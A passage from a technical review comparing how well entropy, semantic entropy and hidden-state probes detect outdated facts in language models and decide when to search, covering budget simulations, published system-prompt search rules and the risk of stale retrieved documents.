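From that starting point, about 60% of the drift probe's lookups corrected a wrong answer, compared with 42% for entropy and 35% for random choice. Entropy needed a lookup budget of 29% to match the drift probe's accuracy at 20%. The probe's lead over entropy shrank from 3.5 points at a 20% budget to 1.1 points at 80%.

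Entropy caught 45% of stale facts, which is hard to reconcile with its AUROC of 0.53 for drift. Semantic entropy had almost the same AUROC, 0.54, but caught only 24%. If 30% of the queries were drifted, a measure that put 45% of the drifted ones in its top fifth would normally have an AUROC of about 0.68. For the AUROC to be only 0.53, the remaining drifted queries would have to be concentrated among the model's most confident answers.

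The two results probably cover different cases. The AUROC covers all drifted queries, but the 45% may cover only stale recalls (names already outdated at the cutoff). Entropy missed 55% of stale recalls in the earlier threshold analysis, so it flagged the other 45%.

The simulation also seems to use a different set of queries or a different standard of correctness. Its starting accuracy is 65%, but on the full dataset the best model answered fewer than a quarter of the queries correctly. If the simulation left out many invented answers to undrifted questions, high entropy would be a better sign of staleness, because fewer high-entropy answers would be wrong for other reasons. The paper doesn't explain these differences. If only the entropy figure refers to stale recalls, it isn't comparable with the rest of the table.

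The second, narrower simulation covered four models and only those queries for which the model named a recorded holder of the role, past or present, which excluded invented names. The researchers counted how many stale errors each trigger placed in its top 20%. They scored every fact with a drift probe that had not been trained on that fact.

| Trigger | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | Average |
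|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtrlA (confidence direction in the hidden states) | 22% | 19% | 4% | 21% | 16% |
| SeaKR | 14% | 27% | 23% | 24% | 22% |
| Semantic entropy | 16% | 25% | 23% | 25% | 22% |
| FLARE | 16% | 31% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Truth probe | 16% | 46% | 33% | 24% | 30% |
| DRAGIN | 19% | 35% | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 38% | 33% | 43% | 13% | 32% |
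| Probe for semantic entropy | 19% | 38% | 43% | 37% | 34% |
| Drift probe | 84% | 54% | 65% | 63% | 66% |

The drift probe came first on every model, but its lead varied a lot. On Llama 3.1 it was only eight points ahead of the truth probe, with a margin of error of seven points on each figure. On Qwen 2.5 it led by 46 points, with margins of about 15 points.

The researchers describe the errors they counted as "confidently wrong", but their margins of error suggest that they did not select errors for high confidence. For three of the four models, the margins roughly fit the total number of answers naming a former holder on drifted facts, such as 37 for Qwen 2.5 and 127 for the larger Gemma. Selecting for high confidence would have put the uncertainty triggers at a disadvantage.

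Only questions about years after the cutoff can produce these errors, and the paper doesn't say whether the simulation also ranked questions about earlier years, so the query year could again have helped the drift probe. Both simulations could usefully include a rule that ranks queries by year alone.

### Search rules in current assistants

Developers can also write rules for when to search. Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts, the instructions its apps place at the start of every conversation. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model the current date and a reliable knowledge cutoff of the end of May 2026. For topics such as current officeholders, the model should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point the user to web search. It should also suggest a search if it is "not certain something it recalls is true".

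The prompt therefore combines a rule about topics that change over time with one about uncertainty. It gives no numerical threshold for either, so the model has to judge its own certainty. The model can also use the cutoff and the current date to work out how much time has passed since training.

These instructions apply to some chats with search turned off. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, chats with search turned on use other versions, which the company doesn't publish. However, an earlier change suggests the same approach. Anthropic had instructed Claude 3.7 to answer most questions from memory and offer a search if one might help. In 2025, it instructed a newer model to answer from memory first for stable information and search immediately for time-sensitive topics. The newer rule sorts topics by how fast they change, but into only two categories.

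A model told to search when necessary may still judge poorly when that is. *RetrievalQA* (2024) tested this judgment on 1,271 questions about recent events and little-known subjects, which models could not answer from memory. Asking a model whether it needed to search was unreliable, and uncertainty triggers depended heavily on the choice of threshold. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether 20 models would decline questions they could not properly answer, including some involving outdated information. Larger models did little better, and training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Both benchmarks predate the leading models of late 2026.

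### When the search result is out of date

Both budget simulations assume that a lookup returns the right answer, but a real search can return an outdated page and turn a correct answer into a stale one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured this risk with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

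One experiment used only questions that a model answered correctly without help, and added one outdated document to the prompt. When a neutral heading gave the document's year, the document overturned 30% of Llama 3.1's correct answers and 37% of Qwen 2.5's. Instructing the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their stored knowledge raised these shares to 66% and 75%. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they could use search results but often failed to reject outdated ones.

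Better knowledge did not prevent outdated documents from misleading the model. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

This risk affects which questions are worth checking. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's own answer is wrong, $o$ the chance that the search returns an outdated page, and $b$ the chance that such a page overturns a correct answer. Assume that a current page always leads to the right answer and that an outdated one never does so when the model was wrong. A search then corrects an error with probability $p(1-o)$ and creates one with probability $(1-p)\,o\,b$. It improves accuracy on average if

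$$p > \frac{o\,b}{1 - o + o\,b}.$$

With Llama 3.1's $b$ of 0.30, searching is worthwhile when the error risk exceeds 7% if one page in five is outdated, or 23% if half are. When Qwen 2.5 is instructed to follow the document, its $b$ is 0.75, and these thresholds rise to 16% and 43%. Accounting for the cost of searching would raise them further.

Combined with the product formula, this gives the time after which an answer is worth checking. The football coach in the earlier example has 90% confidence at the cutoff and one change every four years. If the threshold is a 23% chance of error, a search becomes worthwhile about seven and a half months after the cutoff. The obscure district seat, with 60% confidence, is worth checking from the start. The calculation assumes that errors in the model and in the page are independent, but a recent change makes both more likely.

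Even a current page may not help if the model receives an old copy of its text. Resoneo (2026), a consultancy, reverse-engineered more than 1,200 ChatGPT answers from July 2026 and reports that the system opened the page itself in just over one case in 80. In the other cases, the model received about three lines of text that another system had prepared earlier. These findings are one company's reconstruction, not OpenAI's account.

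Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document with two different current dates, one before and one after the document's advice was replaced. Changing only the date had little effect on the answers across 50 reversals of advice. If the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. The smaller models improved less.

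The researchers also tried to remove old documents before the model saw them. They ranked one current and two outdated documents by relevance and recency. When the dates were accurate, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Without dates the benefit was small, and wrong dates could move an outdated document to the top.

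## What the experiments share and where they differ

The table shows how the experiments on uncertainty and changing facts differ in what they try to detect, which facts they compare and how they measure uncertainty. For comparison, it also includes a test of semantic entropy on ordinary wrong answers, from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues.

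| Study | Target | Comparison | Measure | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pletenev and colleagues | Mutable questions | Mutable and evergreen questions | Perplexity, mean token entropy | 11 (7 to 72 billion parameters) | AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.70, converted from correlations |
| Fierro and colleagues | Mutable relations | Mutable facts and facts with several fixed answers | First-token probability | 6 (7 billion) | 0.04 to 0.13 lower for mutable facts |
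| Marjanović and colleagues | Facts with edited Wikidata entries | Edited and unedited facts from the same relations | Semantic entropy | 3 (7 billion) | From 2% lower to 6% higher for edited facts |
| Dey and colleagues | Same as the two studies above | Same as the two studies above | First-token probability, semantic entropy | 9 (1 to 12 billion) | Lower confidence on MuLan's mutable facts, slightly higher on DynamicQA's edited facts |
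| Elbadry and colleagues | Drifted facts | Drifted and undrifted facts about roles that change hands | Semantic entropy, token entropy and others | 6 (2 to 9 billion) | Average AUROC of 0.49 to 0.54 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Wrong answers | Right and wrong answers | Semantic entropy | 6 (7 to 70 billion) | Average AUROC of 0.79 |

Semantic entropy did much better at detecting wrong answers (0.79) than drifted facts (0.54). Both studies tested the chat version of Llama-2 7B and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, so the measure works on models of this kind. The studies also used different questions, but the score probably fell mainly because the target changed from wrong answers to drifted facts.

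### Changeable questions and changed facts

EverGreenQA found a weak link between a model's uncertainty and whether a fact can change, while the drift study found almost no link between uncertainty and whether a fact had drifted. Both results can be right, because nearly all the facts in the drift study were changeable. If models are slightly less certain about changeable facts, that extra uncertainty applies to drifted and undrifted facts alike, so it can't help tell the two apart.

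Three models appear in both studies, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference. The EverGreenQA correlations for mean token entropy convert to AUROCs of 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.65 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.64 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For drift, the same models' token entropy scored 0.57, 0.55 and 0.47. The drift scores have margins of error of about 0.1, so the result for any one model is inconclusive, but all three are lower than the EverGreenQA scores.

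The choice of comparison group can greatly affect the results. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are evergreen, and 30% of the mutable ones concern facts that have drifted. Suppose also that uncertainty separates mutable from evergreen questions with an AUROC of 0.70, but contains no information about which mutable facts have drifted.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mutable and evergreen questions | 0.70 |
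| Drifted facts and all other questions | 0.62 |
| Drifted and undrifted mutable facts | 0.50 |

The middle value is a weighted average. About 59% of the questions without drift are evergreen, so the AUROC is 0.59 × 0.70 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.62. A study could therefore report some success at detecting outdated knowledge just by including evergreen questions, such as "Who was the first chancellor of the Federal Republic?"

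The comparison group may be only part of the explanation, because the models in the drift study also invented names about equally often for drifted and undrifted facts. That would hide a signal that depends on wrong answers. Researchers could test how much each factor matters by adding evergreen questions about equally well-known subjects to the drift dataset and making all three comparisons with the same models.

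### Why later changes leave no trace in the weights

A model's weights are frozen when training ends, so the probabilities it computes afterwards depend only on those weights and the prompt. If a football club dismisses its coach a year later, the question "Who coaches the club?" still produces the same probabilities, and so the same entropy.

Suppose the training text names one office-holder in 95% of cases and another in 5%, and the model's probabilities match this split. The entropy is

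$$H = -0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.20.$$

With a 50-50 split, it is 0.69. If a third person takes office after the cutoff, neither value changes, even though the model's answer is now out of date in both cases.

Uncertainty can therefore be related to a later change only through what was already predictable at the cutoff. Let $D$ be the training text, $H$ the model's entropy on a question and $C$ the event that the answer changes later. Since training produces $H$ from $D$ without any knowledge of $C$,

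$$P(C \mid H, D) = P(C \mid D).$$

Entropy might be useful as a summary of how often an answer has changed, since nobody knows everything in the training text. It adds no information about the future beyond what that text contains.

Entropy is not a very good summary of how often a fact changes. Two offices might each have changed hands once in the ten years before the cutoff, one after nine and a half years and the other after five. If the training text mentions each holder in proportion to their time in office, the mentions split 95 to 5 for the first office and 50 to 50 for the second. Both offices have the same rate of change, but their entropies are 0.20 and 0.69. For the first office, the model would also confidently name someone who had left six months before the cutoff.

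Even a better measure of past turnover would have limited value for detecting drift. Suppose half of all offices are turbulent, with a 40% chance of a change between the cutoff and today, and the other half are steady, with a 10% chance. Turbulent offices then account for 80% of the drifted facts and 40% of the undrifted ones. If uncertainty separates turbulent from steady offices with an AUROC of 0.65, the earlier formula for flawed labels gives its AUROC for drift:

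$$0.5 + (0.80 - 0.40)(0.65 - 0.5) = 0.56$$

This is only slightly above the values Elbadry and colleagues found. Even a measure that separated the two kinds of office perfectly would reach only 0.70.

The same limit applies to hidden states, so the drift probe's higher scores cannot reflect news from after the cutoff either.

In practice, a model may have been trained on some text from after its published cutoff, for instance during instruction tuning. The prompt can also contain new information. For example, a user who asks why a governor resigned implies that the governor has resigned.

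One explanation from Elbadry and colleagues doesn't fit this argument. They suggest that contrast-consistent search does slightly better than chance because, for drifted facts, a model stores the outdated answer together with partial evidence of the current one. But the current holder of a drifted role normally took office after the cutoff, so the training text might mention that person as a candidate or deputy but could not report the appointment. A model is much more likely to store evidence for both answers if the change happened before the cutoff.

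### Errors that a model repeats

Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's probabilities, but those probabilities still contain no information about events after the training data ends.

Farquhar and colleagues are clear about what semantic entropy can detect. They designed it for answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers distinguish this from errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data. Their method, they write, "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". (They call the arbitrary errors confabulations, a narrower use of the word than the one above, which also covers invented answers that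 a model repeats.)

Whether semantic entropy can help detect stale answers depends on how consistently the model repeats them. If a model names the same former coach in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero. If it names one former coach six times and another four times, the entropy is 0.67, which could reveal a problem even though both names are out of date.

The AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers is a poor guide to how well the method detects stale ones. Farquhar and colleagues call their results a lower bound for detecting arbitrary errors, because the tests included consistent errors that the method isn't meant to catch. A test with many stale answers would probably contain more of these errors, which would lower the AUROC.

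The sampling settings can also hide competing answers. If a model's probabilities split 95 to 5 between two names, all ten samples agree about 60% of the time. Marjanović and colleagues describe their sampling temperature as high, but Dey and colleagues report that the original implementation used 0.5, which squares the odds between two tokens. If a single token separates the names, the odds rise from 19 to 1 to 361 to 1, and all ten samples agree 97% of the time. DynamicQA might therefore have missed competing answers even if its labels had been reliable.

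Elbadry and colleagues give another reason why output measures might fail. They measured how much each feed-forward layer contributes to the score of the word a model produces. The pattern across layers was very similar for stale recalls and confabulations, with correlations from 0.82 to almost 1. They conclude that the output contains little trace of whether a name is outdated or invented. But they don't report the same comparison with correct answers. If the pattern for correct answers is just as similar, the correlations may only show that the layers have much the same roles whenever a model gives a name.

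### Other influences on uncertainty

Several properties of a question that are unrelated to time can raise or lower uncertainty. If they differ between the groups being compared, they can create or hide a correlation between uncertainty and mutability. The next table shows how each dataset's experiments handle them.

| Influence | EverGreenQA | MuLan | DynamicQA | Drift dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
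| Popularity of the subject | No control | Checked for probes, not for confidence | Measured, but groups not matched | Related check for the drift probe only |
| Number of correct answers | No control | Control group with several fixed answers | Same relations in both groups | One correct answer per query |
| Type of answer | No control | No control | Same relations in both groups | Separate results by relation for the drift probe and past rate of change only |
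| Length of answer | Average over tokens | First token only | No control | Tested as a separate score |
| Wording | No control | Five wordings per relation | Same templates in both groups | Same question format |
| Instruction tuning | Tuned models only | Tuned and untuned models | Tuned models only, untuned ones added in the reproduction | Tuned models only |

Marjanović and colleagues found that semantic entropy did not reflect how popular the subjects in DynamicQA were. This is odd, because models should be more certain about subjects that appear often in their training text. They suggest that semantic entropy may also reflect other effects of training, such as words that often occur together.

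Questions with several correct answers could hide a link between uncertainty and time-sensitivity in EverGreenQA. The annotation guide classifies "What are the tallest mountains?" as an open-ended question, for which a good answer lists several examples. A model may be unsure which mountain to name first even if it knows them all. Many such questions are evergreen, so they could raise the average uncertainty of the evergreen group and make its difference from the mutable group look smaller.

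The type of answer matters too. The EverGreenQA examples include "How old is Mike Tyson?", whose answer is a number, and "Who is Messi?", whose answer is a description. Dates are a particular problem for semantic entropy. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. If one group of questions in a dataset has more dates as answers than the other, the groups could differ in semantic entropy for reasons unrelated to changing facts.

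Averaging over tokens does not fully remove the effect of length. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the first token of a name and 1 to every other token. The perplexity is 1.49 for a three-token answer, but 1.11 for a twelve-token sentence containing the same name. A model that answers one kind of question in full sentences will therefore look more certain on those questions.

In the drift study, answer length had an AUROC of 0.63 for Llama 3.1 and 0.60 for Gemma 2 9B. On both models this was higher than any other output measure, although the margins of error were about 0.1. An ensemble of the output measures did no better on average than token entropy alone, with both at an AUROC of 0.53.

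Besides depending on length, DynamicQA's semantic entropy failed to reflect a large gain in accuracy. In the reproduction by Dey and colleagues, Llama-2-Chat's accuracy on static questions rose from 23% to 85% when the prompt included a passage containing an answer. The model should have become much more certain, but its semantic entropy only fell from 15.16 to 15.13, and Mistral's rose slightly.

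On temporal facts, however, the passages lowered semantic entropy by 6% to 14% in all three models. Marjanović and colleagues saw a similar drop in the original study and suggest that the passages reduced the conflict between stored answers. This drop is the best sign of competing answers in DynamicQA, but semantic entropy is hard to trust here because it barely changes with the passages on static facts.

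The two main studies word their questions differently. Every query in the drift dataset names a year, unlike questions such as "Who is the president?", and naming the year can reduce the competition between stored answers. Elbadry and colleagues showed this with pairs of prompts that differed only in the year, such as 2016 and 2024, and had different correct answers. They copied the model's hidden state at a single position from the first prompt into the second. With the best choice of layer and position, this restored 86% to 106% of the lead that the first prompt's answer had over the second's, depending on the model. The models therefore use the year to choose between names, so some of the uncertainty measured on EverGreenQA may disappear in the drift dataset.

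Instruction tuning raised first-token confidence in all three of MuLan's model families, but had a mixed effect on the gap between mutable facts and facts with several fixed answers. The gap shrank from 0.13 to 0.04 in Llama-2, but grew from 0.07 to 0.11 in Falcon and from 0.09 to 0.12 between LLaMA and its tuned version, Alpaca. Some of these changes may come from the prompts, because Fierro and colleagues gave the tuned models instructions but gave the others only an unfinished sentence.

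DynamicQA has the best-matched groups but unreliable labels, while EverGreenQA has careful labels but hardly any matching. Researchers could combine these strengths with simple pairs of questions, such as "Who is the head coach of Chelsea?" and "Who was the head coach of Chelsea in March 2015?" The first question is mutable and the second evergreen, but both have the same subject and type of answer. The remaining difference is that only the second contains a date. Researchers could estimate the date's effect by also asking the first question with today's date added.

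### Telling competing answers from missing knowledge

Uncertainty might become a better sign that a fact can change if researchers could measure competing answers separately from missing knowledge. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes a way to do this. It contrasts the coach of Forest Green Rovers, a little-known English club that a model's training text may barely mention, with the coach of Chelsea, where the text names several people who each held the job at some time.

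Their proposal uses two numbers. If the training text gives answer $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, these are

$$N = \sum_i n_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} \log \frac{n_i}{N}.$$

A low $N$ indicates missing knowledge, and a high $H$ indicates competing answers. Probes would learn to predict both numbers from the model's hidden states, so the system would not need repeated samples.

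This could distinguish the club with eight coaches from the poet with eight possible birthplaces in the earlier example. The entropy of the model's answers is 2.08 in both cases. But the training text might name the club's coaches 8,000 times and never mention the poet's birthplace, so $N$ would be 8,000 for the club and zero for the poet.

The three researchers propose that the system search when the model lacks the knowledge, and give the model more time to reason when answers compete. The model could then list Chelsea's coaches and choose the most recent. But if Chelsea has appointed someone since the training cutoff, reasoning will at best find the latest name in the training text, so a system that needs a current answer should also search when answers compete.

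The two probes have not yet been tested. A preliminary experiment with Llama-2-Chat on Natural Questions used semantic entropy to decide when to search. This improved results by 5.9% over answering from memory and by 3.3% over searching every time. The experiment supports using uncertainty to trigger searches, but it doesn't show that a system can identify the type of uncertainty.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses sampled answers to attribute a model's uncertainty to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. The researchers tested this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 on AmbigQA, a set of questions with several valid answers. When they clarified the questions to check the results, uncertainty fell most where the method had identified ambiguity and least where it had identified a knowledge gap.

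The test was not specific to changing facts, but it would be easy to adapt by using a date as the clarification. One could measure semantic entropy for "Who coaches the club?" with and without a year that precedes the cutoff. If the model has learned all eight coaches and their dates, adding the year should reduce the entropy from 2.08 to nearly zero. Adding a date to the question about the poet's birthplace should make little difference. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on time-dependent questions. A large drop would suggest that the question is mutable, but it could not show whether the answer has changed since the cutoff.
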